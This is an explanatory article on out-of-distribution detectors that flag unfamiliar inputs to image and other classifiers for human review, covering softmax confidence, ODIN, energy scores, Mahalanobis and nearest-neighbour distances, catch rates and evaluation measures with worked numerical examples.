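# Out-of-distribution detectors as triggers for human review of model outputs

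## What is an out-of-distribution detector, and how can it call in a person?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a rule that scores how much an input differs from a machine-learning model's training data and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The term dates from 2017, and the research behind it began with the observation that neural networks are often overconfident about kinds of input that were absent from their training data. The alarm can be used to call in a person. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that warns the driver and hands over control when a scene is unlike anything in its training data.

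A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. If it was trained only on photographs of cats and dogs, it will label a squirrel "cat" or "dog" because those are its only categories. Harris, Capiola and colleagues had people work with such a model in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (2025). Participants had 18 seconds to look over 15 pictures, each with the model's answer below it. A green border meant that the model's confidence was 80% or more, and a yellow border meant that it was lower. Participants could keep the model's answer or choose "cat", "dog" or "other" from a menu. The model misclassified only squirrels and other small mammals in one version of the task, and only cats and dogs in the other.

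The squirrel problem comes from the closed-world assumption, under which a standard classifier works as if its training data contained every category there is. Harris and colleagues note that such a model tends to put the squirrel in a known category with high confidence.

People are interested in alarms partly because human attention is scarce. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) point out in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* that camera traps, which take a picture whenever something moves nearby, produce more images than rangers and scientists can inspect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same observation about software, where AI agents can write more code but the capacity to review it does not grow with them. A model's own confidence is also an unreliable guide to where people should look once conditions change. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*,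 Valdenegro-Toro (2026) reproduces an experiment in which the mismatch between confidence and accuracy grew as the test images became more corrupted. In another example from the same lecture notes, as a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto became more blurred, the AI model Claude went from naming the bridge to placing it at Lake Como in Italy, while its stated confidence stayed between 60% and 90%.

### Familiar and novel inputs

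An input is familiar, or in-distribution, if it is of a kind that the training data contained. It is novel, or out-of-distribution, if it comes from a different distribution, whether it differs in category or appearance. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for comparing detectors, mathematically defines a distribution as novel if it puts practically all of its probability in a region where the training distribution puts practically none. Photographs of cars are novel in this sense to a classifier of animals. Many less clear cases don't meet this strict definition. Valdenegro-Toro also counts a dog breed missing from the training photographs as novel, though it may look much like the breeds that were included.

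The squirrel is an example of semantic shift: it belongs to a category that the training data lacked. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a bicycle shown to a system that has no bicycle category. In covariate shift, the category is known but the input looks different from the training data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, mention a vision model that learned from daytime images and has to work at night. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of drawings of dogs shown to a model that learned dogs from photographs.

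Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift. Yang and colleagues report that most work on detectors targets only semantic shift, because people expect a good model to cope with a change of style or setting. They make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical images, where a cautious model should answer only when the input matches its training data. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as familiar because the right answer is still "dog". That is a reasonable goal for a classifier, but it fits poorly with human review, because if the blur leads the model to answer "cat", a person ought to look, and a detector that ignores blur will not send the picture. *PairAudit* (Tao and Jiang, 2026) describes a related problem in computer security, where a new subtype of attack can pass for harmless traffic even though the correct label, "attack", was available to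 the model.

Novelty also comes in degrees. For the cat-and-dog classifier, a fox is near novelty because it closely resembles the training data, while a house is far novelty. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) describes near novelty as involving similar categories and styles, and adds an even harder "adjacent" case, in which the same face appears with a different expression.

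The line between near and far is not settled. *OpenOOD* (2022), the predecessor of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, reserves "far" for inputs that have an obvious change of style as well as a new category. It classes small pictures of clothing as near to handwritten digits because the backgrounds look alike, but Valdenegro-Toro lists the same pictures as far. For ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 categories, Zhang and colleagues sorted the novel test images into near and far by how well detectors did on them. "Near" therefore partly means "hard to detect", so it is unsurprising that detectors do worse on near images.

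### From a score to a person's decision

The steps between an input and a person's decision are the same whether the model sorts wildlife pictures or proposes targets for a weapon. The squirrel photograph goes in. The classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each of its categories, and the highest logit gives the answer, say "cat". A second formula then computes a novelty score, from the logits or from the network's internal representation of the picture. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that such formulas measure the model's uncertainty or the picture's distance from the training data, and that neither is the same thing as novelty. Whatever the formula, the detector compares its result with a threshold:

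flag the input x if S(x) ≥ λ; otherwise let it pass

Here S(x) is the novelty score and λ is the threshold. The yellow border in the cat-and-dog task follows the same kind of rule. If the score is 100% minus the model's confidence, the border turns yellow when the score is above 20%.

The choice of λ determines how much work people get. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study in environmental monitoring, reports that one detector flagged between 1.2% and 16.6% of familiar cases, depending on its setting. At new measuring stations, the default setting flagged every day of data, so everything went to a person, as it would have without a detector. This was defensible, since error rates at those stations ranged from 33.6% to 82.8%, and full review was the lowest-cost policy at eight of the ten.

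Flagged cases go into a review queue of limited size. In their experiments, Tao and Jiang allowed reviewers a tenth of the cases. Under a limit like that, each case added to the queue displaces another. The limit also determines the threshold, because reviewers start with the highest scores and stop when they run out of time.

Then a person looks at the case and keeps or changes the answer. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, this review may not be a real check if the reviewer sees too little, arrives too late, has no practical way to check, or lacks the authority to stop anything. An alert doesn't have to go to a person. Hodge and colleagues mention a fallback mode with reduced performance instead.

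With the yellow border, the person sees every picture and the model's answer to each, with some answers flagged. In a different design, the system defers a case to a person and withholds its own answer, so the person judges the case afresh. Bondi and colleagues built a deferral system for camera-trap pictures. A group of models scores each picture between 0 and 1 for the presence of an animal. If the score falls within a certain band, the picture goes to a person; otherwise the models' answer stands. The designers choose the band that gives the highest accuracy under a cap on the number of deferrals. The score reflects the models' uncertainty about the answer and does not directly measure novelty. Bondi and colleagues varied what the person saw with deferred pictures, testing all four combinations: the picture alone, with a note that the model had deferred, with the model's answer, and with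 both.

The two designs also differ in what happens to cases that raise no flag. A person who can see the whole grid can still notice a squirrel with a green border, but a deferral system would not show that image to anyone.

### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and AUROC

Suppose a detector gives three squirrels novelty scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and gives four cats and dogs scores of 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.45, it flags two of the squirrels and one of the pets. The detection rate, which is the share of novel inputs it flags, is 67%. The false-alarm rate, which is the share of familiar inputs it flags, is 25%. With a threshold of 0.25, it flags all three squirrels and two of the four pets, so the rates rise to 100% and 50%.

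AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random novel input scores as more novel than a random familiar one. Three squirrels and four pets make 12 pairs, and the squirrel has the higher score in 10 of them, so the AUROC is 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

A detector with a high AUROC can still make bad misses. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on pictures of clothing, which it cannot classify correctly. The AUROC was 97%, but the network still gave some of the clothing very low uncertainty. A review desk runs at one threshold at a time, so its staff need to know the two rates at that threshold. Hodge and colleagues recommend writing safety requirements in this form, as a maximum rate of one kind of mistake at a stated level of detection.

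Published figures need care because papers differ on which inputs they call "positive". Zhang and colleagues call novel inputs positive. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey of recent methods, counts a novel input that the detector accepts as familiar as a "false positive", and also uses the term "false alarms" for such errors, although the detector did not flag the input. A false positive rate of 20% at a true positive rate of 95%, a common measure, therefore describes different detectors under the two conventions. Under Zhang and colleagues' convention, the detector catches 95% of novel inputs and flags 20% of familiar ones. Under the survey's, it flags 5% of familiar inputs and misses 20% of novel ones. AUROC is the same under both conventions. For other measures, it is safest to check which inputs the detector flagged. A false alarm is a flag on a familiar input, and a miss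 is a novel input that the detector does not flag.

### The catch rate

A detector can do well on all of these measures without anybody correcting a single wrong answer. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way of judging AI agents before companies deploy them, objects to deferral rates on similar grounds: the rate alone gives no information about what becomes of the deferred cases. What a reviewer's employer would want to know is the catch rate, the share of the model's errors that the person corrects. It has two parts:

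catch rate = (share of errors flagged × chance that the person corrects a flagged error) + (share of errors not flagged × chance that the person corrects an unflagged error)

Suppose the detector flags 60% of the errors, and the person corrects 80% of the flagged errors and 10% of the others. The catch rate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 52%. A detector that flags 70% of the errors raises it to 59%. The catch rate rises by seven points rather than ten because flagging an error raises its chance of correction from 10% to 80%, not from zero to 100%. If the person corrects flagged and unflagged errors equally often, improving the detector doesn't change the catch rate.

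Flags can also make review worse. If the same person would have found 55% of the errors by reviewing everything without flags, then the 52% found with flags is a loss. The person has become better at the flagged cases but has stopped looking carefully at the rest. In a deferral system, nobody looks at the rest, so the second part of the formula is zero and the catch rate can't exceed the share of errors flagged.

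That share is easy to confuse with the detection rate. Say the model makes 100 errors. It mislabels 20 squirrels and mixes up 80 cats and dogs. A detector that flags 19 of the squirrels has a detection rate of 95%. If it also flags only 8 of the cats and dogs, it has flagged 27% of the errors.

Experiments often hold one part of the formula fixed to study another. Harris and colleagues put a yellow border on every wrong answer, so 100% of errors were flagged and only the person's behaviour could vary. Tao and Jiang instead tested how cases were selected for review, and assumed that reviewers corrected every wrong answer that reached them. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* partly relaxes that assumption by simulating reviewers who are right 80%, 90% or 95% of the time.

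The catch rate doesn't count the right answers that people change to wrong ones, but these must be subtracted when measuring overall accuracy. Harris and colleagues accounted for both kinds of error in participants' pay, deducting 25 cents for each wrong answer left standing and each right answer changed to a wrong one. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, a reviewer with a catch rate of 52% corrects 26 of them. If the reviewer also changes 2% of the 950 right answers to wrong ones, that adds 19 errors, and accuracy rises only from 95% to 95.7%. At 3%, the reviewer adds more errors than they correct.

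## How do softmax confidence and energy scores detect novelty?

Softmax confidence and energy are among the simplest novelty scores because both come from the logits a classifier already computes. Softmax confidence depends only on how far apart the logits are, while energy also depends on how high they are.

### Logits and the softmax formula

In its last step, a typical classifier takes the network's final-layer activations, a list of numbers that summarise the picture. It multiplies them by a set of learned weights for each category and adds up the products. The sum is that category's logit. A high logit for "cat" means that the picture has many of the features that went with cats in the training data. Logits have no fixed scale and can be negative, so the classifier turns them into probabilities with the softmax formula:

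p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

Here f_k is the logit for category k, and the sum is over all categories. Suppose a classifier of cats, dogs and horses gives a picture the logits 10, 5 and 5. The exponentials are about 22,026, 148 and 148, so "cat" gets 22,026 / 22,323, or 98.7%.

A logit lead of five is enough for near certainty because the exponential function grows so fast. Under the closed-world assumption, the probabilities must also add up to 100% over the known categories, so if a squirrel's logit for "cat" leads by five, the model classifies it as a cat with 98.7% confidence.

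### The maximum softmax probability

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposes a detector based on the maximum softmax probability, the highest probability the model assigns to any class. The detector flags an input if this probability is too low. Written as a novelty score, this is S(x) = 1 − max p_k. One of the paper's motivating examples is a medical model that classifies difficult cases with high confidence when it should flag them for human review.

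The method assumes that novel inputs tend to get a lower top probability than familiar inputs that the model classifies correctly. The probability doesn't have to be accurate, as long as the ranking is roughly right. In one of the first tests, a network trained on handwritten digits gave pictures of random noise an average confidence of 91%, which is far too high to be accurate. But its confidence in real digits was usually higher still, so the AUROC was 90%. The choice of threshold matters a great deal here, because the 80% cut-off behind the yellow border in the cat-and-dog task would have let more than half of that noise through.

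Hendrycks and Gimpel tested softmax confidence on pictures, text and speech, and it beat random guessing in every test. For a model that sorted film reviews into positive and negative, the AUROC was 95% when the novel inputs were reviews of other products. The weakest result came from a model trained on the *Wall Street Journal* to label words by part of speech. On words from weblogs, its average confidence was 93% and the AUROC was only 61%. They attributed this to the similarity in style between weblogs and newspaper text.

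In another experiment, they added background noise to speech recordings, which raised a network's error rate only from 29.7% to 30.4%. Softmax confidence detected restaurant noise with an AUROC of 68%, compared with 95% for an extra component they had trained to recognise distorted recordings. The recordings were plainly different, but the noise barely affected how well the network could tell the categories apart, so its confidence changed little. Softmax confidence detects novelty only to the extent that the novelty makes the known categories harder to distinguish.

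### Temperature scaling and ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tried to widen the gap between familiar and novel inputs without retraining the network. Their detector, ODIN, combines two adjustments. One is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a number T before the softmax step:

p_k = exp(f_k / T) / Σ_j exp(f_j / T)

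At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax formula. A higher T evens out the probabilities but doesn't change their order, so the model's answer stays the same.

Liang and colleagues explain the benefit of flattening the probabilities by looking at the runner-up categories. A photograph of a dog also raises the logit for "cat", because cats and dogs look alike, while the logits for "car" and "truck" stay much lower. Suppose the logits are 10 for dog, 8 for cat, and 0 for car and truck, while a novel picture might have logits of 6, 2, 2 and 2. At T = 1 the top probability is 88% for the dog and 95% for the novel picture, so the detector wrongly treats the dog as more likely to be novel. At T = 10 the figures are 39% and 33%, and the order is right. At high temperatures the score depends mainly on the top logit's average lead over the others, which is 7.3 for the dog and 4 for the novel picture,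 so a single close runner-up has less effect.

ODIN's other adjustment changes every pixel by a tiny amount in whichever direction raises the top probability, then runs the altered picture through the network. This tends to raise the network's confidence more for familiar pictures than for unfamiliar ones. In the main example, which used a network trained on small photographs in ten categories, the detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate rose from 65.3% to 95.7%.

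That figure probably overstates how well ODIN would work in practice. Liang and colleagues chose the temperature and the size of the pixel change separately for each collection of novel pictures, using 1,000 pictures from that collection, though they report that the choice of tuning pictures seemed unimportant. Zhang and colleagues list ODIN among the methods tuned on test data and warn that this leads to overoptimistic results. An organisation that installs a detector seldom has 1,000 examples of the novel inputs it is worried about.

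### The energy score

No choice of temperature can help with a different problem, which is that softmax ignores the overall level of the logits. If every logit rises by five, the probabilities stay exactly as they were. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this information:

E(x) = −T log Σ_k exp(f_k / T)

The sum is the same one that softmax divides by, and the logarithm is the natural one. Lower energy means a more familiar input, so the detector flags inputs whose energy is above a threshold. Three sets of logits show how the two scores differ at T = 1:

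| Logits | Top probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 5 | 98.7% | −10.01 |
| 5, 0, 0 | 98.7% | −5.01 |
| 10, 10, 0 | 50.0% | −10.69 |

A softmax detector gives the top two rows the same score at any temperature. Their energies differ by five because the picture in the top row has much more evidence for every category. With a threshold of −8, an energy detector passes the top row and flags the second. The bottom row could be a photograph of a cat and a dog. Its softmax confidence is low because two categories tie, but its low energy correctly marks it as familiar.

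Liu and colleagues derive an exact relation between the scores at T = 1:

log(max p_k) = E(x) + max f_k

For the top row this is −10.013 + 10, and for the middle row −5.013 + 5, so both come to −0.013. Familiar inputs tend to have a lower energy and a higher top logit, and the log of softmax confidence is the sum of the two, so much of the signal cancels out. In one real case, a familiar photograph and a novel picture of a house number had similar softmax confidences, 1.00 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

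Researchers observe that trained networks usually give familiar inputs higher logits, and therefore lower energy, but the usual training objective doesn't guarantee this. Liu and colleagues argue that training pushes down the energy of the training examples, and that energy therefore tracks how probable an input is under the training distribution. However, the objective depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding five to all of an input's logits would lower its energy by five and leave the objective unchanged.

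In tests on six collections of novel inputs, energy scores detected an average of 67% of the inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 49% for softmax confidence, although their AUROC was only one point higher.

Energy also needs no temperature tuning. Liu and colleagues found that temperatures above 1 made detection worse, whereas they had improved it for ODIN. This is because energy at T = 1 is close to the negative of the top logit. At very high T, it approaches a constant minus the average of all the logits, which can hide one strong category among many weak ones.

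Later methods mostly kept the energy formula and changed the activations that feed into it. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe several in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement*. ReAct caps unusually high activations, while ASH removes the low ones and amplifies the rest. Their own method, SCALE, only amplifies activations, by a factor that tends to be larger for familiar inputs. Like many researchers, they write the energy formula without the minus sign, so in their version a low score triggers the flag.

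### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

A classifier learns boundaries between its categories, and its confidence about a picture depends on which side of the boundaries the picture falls and how far from them. An input very far from a boundary can therefore get high confidence even if it is also very far from every training example. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved an extreme version of this for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common component that passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

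The proof runs as follows. As long as the same ReLUs are passing numbers on, the whole network does nothing but multiply, add and shift, so each logit is a linear function of the input. The possible inputs therefore divide into a finite number of flat-sided regions, with one set of linear formulas in each. Now take any input x and multiply all its numbers by a growing factor α. The input moves outwards along a straight line. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the line crosses only so many borders and then stays in one region for good. From there on, each logit has the form

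f_k(αx) = α s_k + a_k

where s_k and a_k are constants. The category with the largest slope s_k pulls ahead of the others, and its lead grows in proportion to α. With two categories, a lead of 1 gives a confidence of 73%, a lead of 5 gives 99.3%, and a lead of 10 gives 99.995%. As α grows without limit, confidence approaches 100%.

The theorem requires that no two categories have identical linear weights within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network. It holds for almost every direction, except those in which two categories tie exactly for the largest slope. It covers the usual kinds of layer, including convolutional ones, but the network as a whole must be piecewise linear, which rules out smooth activation functions. The inputs must also be free to grow without limit.

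Temperature scaling does not fix this, because dividing the logits by a fixed T only delays confidence's approach to 100%. Energy has the same weakness in many directions. If any logit has a positive slope, the top logit grows and the energy falls without limit, so the input looks increasingly familiar. Energy rises, and eventually triggers a flag, only in directions where all the slopes are negative.

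Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixels have a maximum brightness, but they tested how much of the problem remains. They scaled up pictures of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. The typical factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three others. Most of the scaled pictures had pixels outside the permitted range, so they then forced those pixels back into it. The networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the pictures.

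Those pictures are still noise, made for the purpose. The same networks were less confident on ordinary novel pictures. The digit network's confidence averaged 65% on pictures of clothing, compared with 99% on digits. The theorem therefore shows that inputs that produce extreme confidence exist in almost every direction, but not how often a camera will produce one.

Not every classifier is highly confident far from its training data. Hein and colleagues proved that in a radial basis function network, which scores an input by its closeness to stored examples, confidence becomes evenly spread over the categories as the input moves away from those examples.

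### Why softmax does better on realistic inputs

Softmax confidence detects novelty better than the overconfidence of ReLU networks would suggest. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) argue that this is mainly because a deep network acts as a filter. Its later layers respond to the features that separate the training categories and drop most other information. A novel picture usually has few of those features, or has them in odd combinations, so its final-layer activations tend to be weak. This brings the logits closer together, which lowers confidence just as raising the temperature would.

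They tested the idea on black-and-white digits of 9 by 9 pixels. After training a network on these, they generated more than 100 million random patterns and looked at the ones with the highest confidence for each digit. All of those had visible traces of the digit.

On this account, the scaled-up inputs in the theorem are a poor guide to images. Making a digit brighter moves it away from the training data mathematically, but Pearce and colleagues question whether a brighter digit should count as novel at all.

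They also estimated how much different causes contribute to the failures of softmax confidence. They trained networks on each of five image collections and used the other four as novel inputs. A softmax-based score had an average AUROC of 88.4%, while a score based on how common the final-layer activations were in the training data reached 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to novel inputs that land in high-confidence regions and familiar inputs that are ambiguous. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points to overlap, where novel and familiar inputs have practically the same activations, though some of this could be error in how they modelled the activations. Still, the split suggests that the overconfidence described by the theorem is the smaller problem on pictures of this kind.

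### When energy fails too

Overlapping activations are as bad for energy as for softmax confidence, because both scores are calculated from the logits, which are calculated from the final-layer activations. If images of a squirrel and a cat produce the same activations, they have the same softmax confidence and the same energy.

Li and colleagues give the example of an aeroplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. The network has learned only what separates cats from dogs. If part of the aeroplane strongly activates one of those features, the logits could be 10 and 0, and the energy will be as low as a real cat's. They found a similar case in ImageNet classifiers, where softmax confidence, energy and similar scores did no better than chance at telling striped textures from familiar photographs. Across 14 networks and several collections of novel images, such scores detected on average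 less than 40% of the novel images at a 5% false-alarm rate.

Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) observe in *COSTARR* that existing methods detect novelty by the absence of familiar features. This can fail when an image also contains something familiar. In a photograph of a dog with a squirrel beside it, the dog supplies plenty of familiar evidence, and the squirrel may not reduce it. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) reports that anomaly detection methods of this kind consistently miss anomalies whose unusual features the network doesn't represent well. Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that some of the missing information is present in the network but gets lost in the last step, where small weights shrink features that don't help to separate the known categories. Their method therefore uses the features both before and after that step.

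Energy can also raise false alarms. A dog that is small, distant or half hidden may give weak evidence for every category and so have high energy, even though it is familiar. Energy's advantage on pictures with several objects, like the cat and dog in the table, also doesn't always appear in practice. Li and colleagues found that ImageNet photographs with several applicable labels had much higher uncertainty scores than other familiar pictures. Scores based on logits separated these photographs from novel pictures with an AUROC of only about 60%.

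### What the scores cost to run

None of these scores requires retraining the model, but they differ in how much work they add and how much access to the model the operator needs.

| Score | Extra work per input | Access needed | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Almost none | Top probability | Threshold |
| Energy | Almost none | All the logits | Threshold |
| ODIN | One backward pass and one more forward pass | The network itself | Threshold, temperature, size of pixel change |

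A forward pass runs the input through the network once. A backward pass calculates how each pixel affects the confidence, so the operator needs the model's weights or a supplier who will do the calculation.

A company that buys its model as a service can't calculate energy scores if the service returns only probabilities, because adding a constant to every logit changes the energy but not the probabilities. Rounding can also spoil softmax confidence. Pearce and colleagues note that the top probability is sometimes so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1 for both familiar and novel inputs, so the score can't rank them. Anyone with access to the logits can fix this by dividing them by ten before the softmax step.

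An operator can set the threshold for softmax confidence or energy using only familiar inputs, for example at the level that flags 5% of them. But an energy of −8 is meaningful only for the network that produced it, so the operator has to set a new threshold whenever the model changes, and a reviewer can't read the number as a probability.

Retraining is optional. Liu and colleagues also trained a network to give low energy to familiar pictures and high energy to a large collection of unrelated ones, which raised the average detection rate in their tests from 67% to 97%. This requires pictures that can stand in for the novel inputs the model will later encounter, and it may have side effects. When Li and colleagues tried outlier exposure, a similar method that trains the model to be uncertain about unrelated pictures, the model's accuracy fell by more than 10% on familiar categories whose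 appearance had changed.

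## How do Mahalanobis distance and ensembles detect novelty?

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a picture's internal features lie from those of the training pictures, and ensembles compare the answers of several networks. Softmax confidence and energy, by contrast, both come from one network's logits. Outlier exposure changes the network by training it on examples of novel inputs.

### A network's internal features

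Every layer of a network produces a list of activations, or features. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges. If the final layer's list contains 512 numbers, they place the picture at a point in a 512-dimensional space. Training moves pictures of the same category close together, so the cats form one cloud of points and the dogs another. A squirrel that the network confidently labels "cat" may still lie well outside the cloud of cats.

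### The Mahalanobis detector

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) turned this idea into a detector that needs no retraining. The operator runs the labelled training pictures through the network and averages the features of each category c to get its mean, μ_c. The operator then measures how the features spread around their own category's mean, and pools the results into a single covariance matrix, Σ, for all categories. The matrix records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together.

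A new picture with features z gets as its novelty score the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean:

S(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for less in directions where the features normally vary a lot. Suppose two features vary independently around a mean of (0, 0), with variances of 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both two units from the mean in ordinary distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. The point (2, 0) is one standard deviation from the mean, which is unremarkable, while (0, 2) is four standard deviations away. A threshold of 9 on the squared distance would flag only (0, 2).

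The covariance matrix also makes the distance larger for unusual combinations of feature values. If two features each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, the point (1, 1) has a squared distance of 1.1 from the mean, while (1, −1) has a squared distance of 10. Values of 1 and −1 are not unusual for either feature alone, but these features usually rise and fall together.

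Lee and colleagues justify the detector through a link with softmax. If every category's features form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud, and all the clouds have the same shape, then the probabilities of the categories have exactly the softmax form. Multiplying out the squared distance shows what softmax loses:

(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) = zᵀΣ⁻¹z − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The term zᵀΣ⁻¹z is the same for every category, so it cancels when softmax compares them, but it grows faster than the other terms as a picture moves away from the training data. The Mahalanobis score keeps this term, so it can flag the scaled-up inputs for which Hein and colleagues proved that confidence approaches 100%. The logits can only grow apart without limit if the final-layer features also move without limit, which takes the features arbitrarily far from every mean.

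A network can end in a softmax step whatever the shape of its features, so the link doesn't prove that real features form such clouds. Lee and colleagues found indirect evidence that they do, since assigning each picture to the category with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the softmax answer.

The test used a network trained on small photographs in ten categories, with pictures of house numbers as the novel inputs. At a 5% false-alarm rate, softmax confidence detected 32% of the novel inputs, the plain Mahalanobis score detected 55%, and ODIN detected 87%. Two additions raised the Mahalanobis detection rate to 96%. The first changes every pixel slightly, as ODIN does, but in the direction that shortens the distance. The second computes the distance at several layers and takes a weighted sum, because early layers keep details that the final layer drops.

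Lee and colleagues chose the settings for these additions using 1,000 of the novel pictures. They also tried choosing them without novel pictures, using familiar ones and copies altered to fool the network. For one network with 100 categories, the detection rate on house numbers then fell from 92% to 42%. That was still double the 20% rate from using softmax confidence, and it is the more realistic figure for practical use.

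Once reviewers have labelled enough flagged squirrels, the operator can add a squirrel category without retraining the network, by computing the category's mean, storing it with the others, and updating the covariance. In tests by Lee and colleagues, this handled new categories better than retraining only the softmax layer.

### When the clouds are not bell-shaped

The Mahalanobis score detects novelty much better with some networks than with others. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested the score with two ImageNet classifiers on the same novel photographs. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected 69% of the photographs with one network but only 42% with the other, although the second was the more accurate classifier.

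They traced the problem to the length of the feature vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If the clouds were bell-shaped, nearly all these lengths would be close to the same value with about a thousand features. In the network with the poor detector, they varied widely both within and between categories. Pictures with longer feature vectors got higher novelty scores, whether or not they were familiar. Plain black or single-colour images, which activate the network only weakly, could therefore pass as familiar. Weak activations tend to lower softmax confidence and raise energy, so those scores are more likely to flag such images.

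The fix is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the score. Müller and Hein tried this on 44 ImageNet networks and five collections of novel images. The average detection rate rose from 57.5% to 65.1%, compared with 47% for both softmax confidence and energy. Energy clearly beat softmax confidence in tests by Liu and colleagues, but not on these networks. The network with the poor detector failed ten of 17 simple tests with noise and plain images before the fix and none after it.

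The repair has one theoretical drawback. Fixing the length of the feature vectors limits how far they can be from the means, so the score is no longer guaranteed to rise for the inputs in Hein and colleagues' proof.

A covariance that fits some categories better than others also concentrates false alarms in certain categories, so a reviewer would keep seeing false alarms from the same ones. With the threshold set to flag 5% of familiar pictures, the flagged pictures came from only 634 of the 1,000 categories before the repair and from 728 after it.

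### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance fails in a different way when novel inputs resemble the training data. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) trained a network on small photographs in 100 categories and tested it on photographs from ten other categories of everyday objects. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 75%, worse than the 80% for softmax confidence.

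The squared distance is a sum over all directions in the feature space. Ren and colleagues found that the novel pictures stood out in the 120 directions with the most variance, but were about as far from the means as familiar pictures in all the rest. Those other directions still contributed much of the total and drowned out the difference. Their remedy is to subtract the distance to a single cloud fitted to all the training data, ignoring the categories:

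relative distance = min_c MD_c(z) − MD_0(z)

Here MD_c is the squared distance to category c and MD_0 is the squared distance to the pooled data from all categories. Suppose two equally common categories have means at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), with a variance of 1 in both features. The pooled data then have a mean of (0, 0) and variances of 10 and 1.

| Features | Distance to nearest category | Distance to all data | Relative distance |
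|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 9 | 9.9 | −0.9 |
| (0, 0) | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| (3, 10) | 100 | 100.9 | −0.9 |

The ordinary score is the same for (3, 3) and (0, 0). The relative score passes (3, 3), which is unusual only in a feature that doesn't separate the categories, and flags (0, 0), which falls between them. But it also passes (3, 10), which is ten standard deviations out. The subtraction removes novelty in shared features along with the noise, so the relative score works better for near novelty than for far novelty.

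With the relative score, the AUROC rose to 81% in Ren and colleagues' test, and from 53% to 69% in a test on bacterial DNA. The gain mostly disappeared when they took a large pre-trained network and trained it further on the familiar categories. With one such network, the ordinary score reached 94% on the 100-category task and the relative score reached 93%. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that the relative score becomes less effective when there are many features, because their correlations are hard to estimate. Among Müller and Hein's 44 networks, the relative score was barely better than the ordinary score, and dividing each feature vector by its length helped more.

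### Nearest-neighbour distance

A mean can be a poor summary of a category. If half the dog photographs show faces and half show whole bodies, their features may form two clumps with a gap between them. The mean then lies in the gap, and a novel picture whose features fall near it gets a score near zero, even though no training picture is close to it.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem by dropping the means. Its detector stores a feature vector for each training picture, scaled to length one, and scores a new picture by the distance from its vector to the k-th closest stored vector. Using the k-th neighbour rather than the closest keeps one odd training picture from making new pictures near it look familiar. A statistical test in the paper also rejected the bell-shaped distribution that Lee and colleagues had assumed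 for the features.

On one ImageNet network, at a 5% false-alarm rate, the nearest-neighbour score detected an average of 45% of novel images, the energy score 42%, and the Mahalanobis score 13%. The nearest-neighbour score detected 89% of photographs of textures but 22% of photographs of places, while the energy score detected 46% and 35% respectively. Retraining the network to pull pictures of the same category closer together raised the nearest-neighbour average to 62%.

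Searching over a million stored training pictures added only about 3 milliseconds to the 7 that the network took to classify an image. With a random 1% of the training pictures, the extra time was negligible and detection was about as good.

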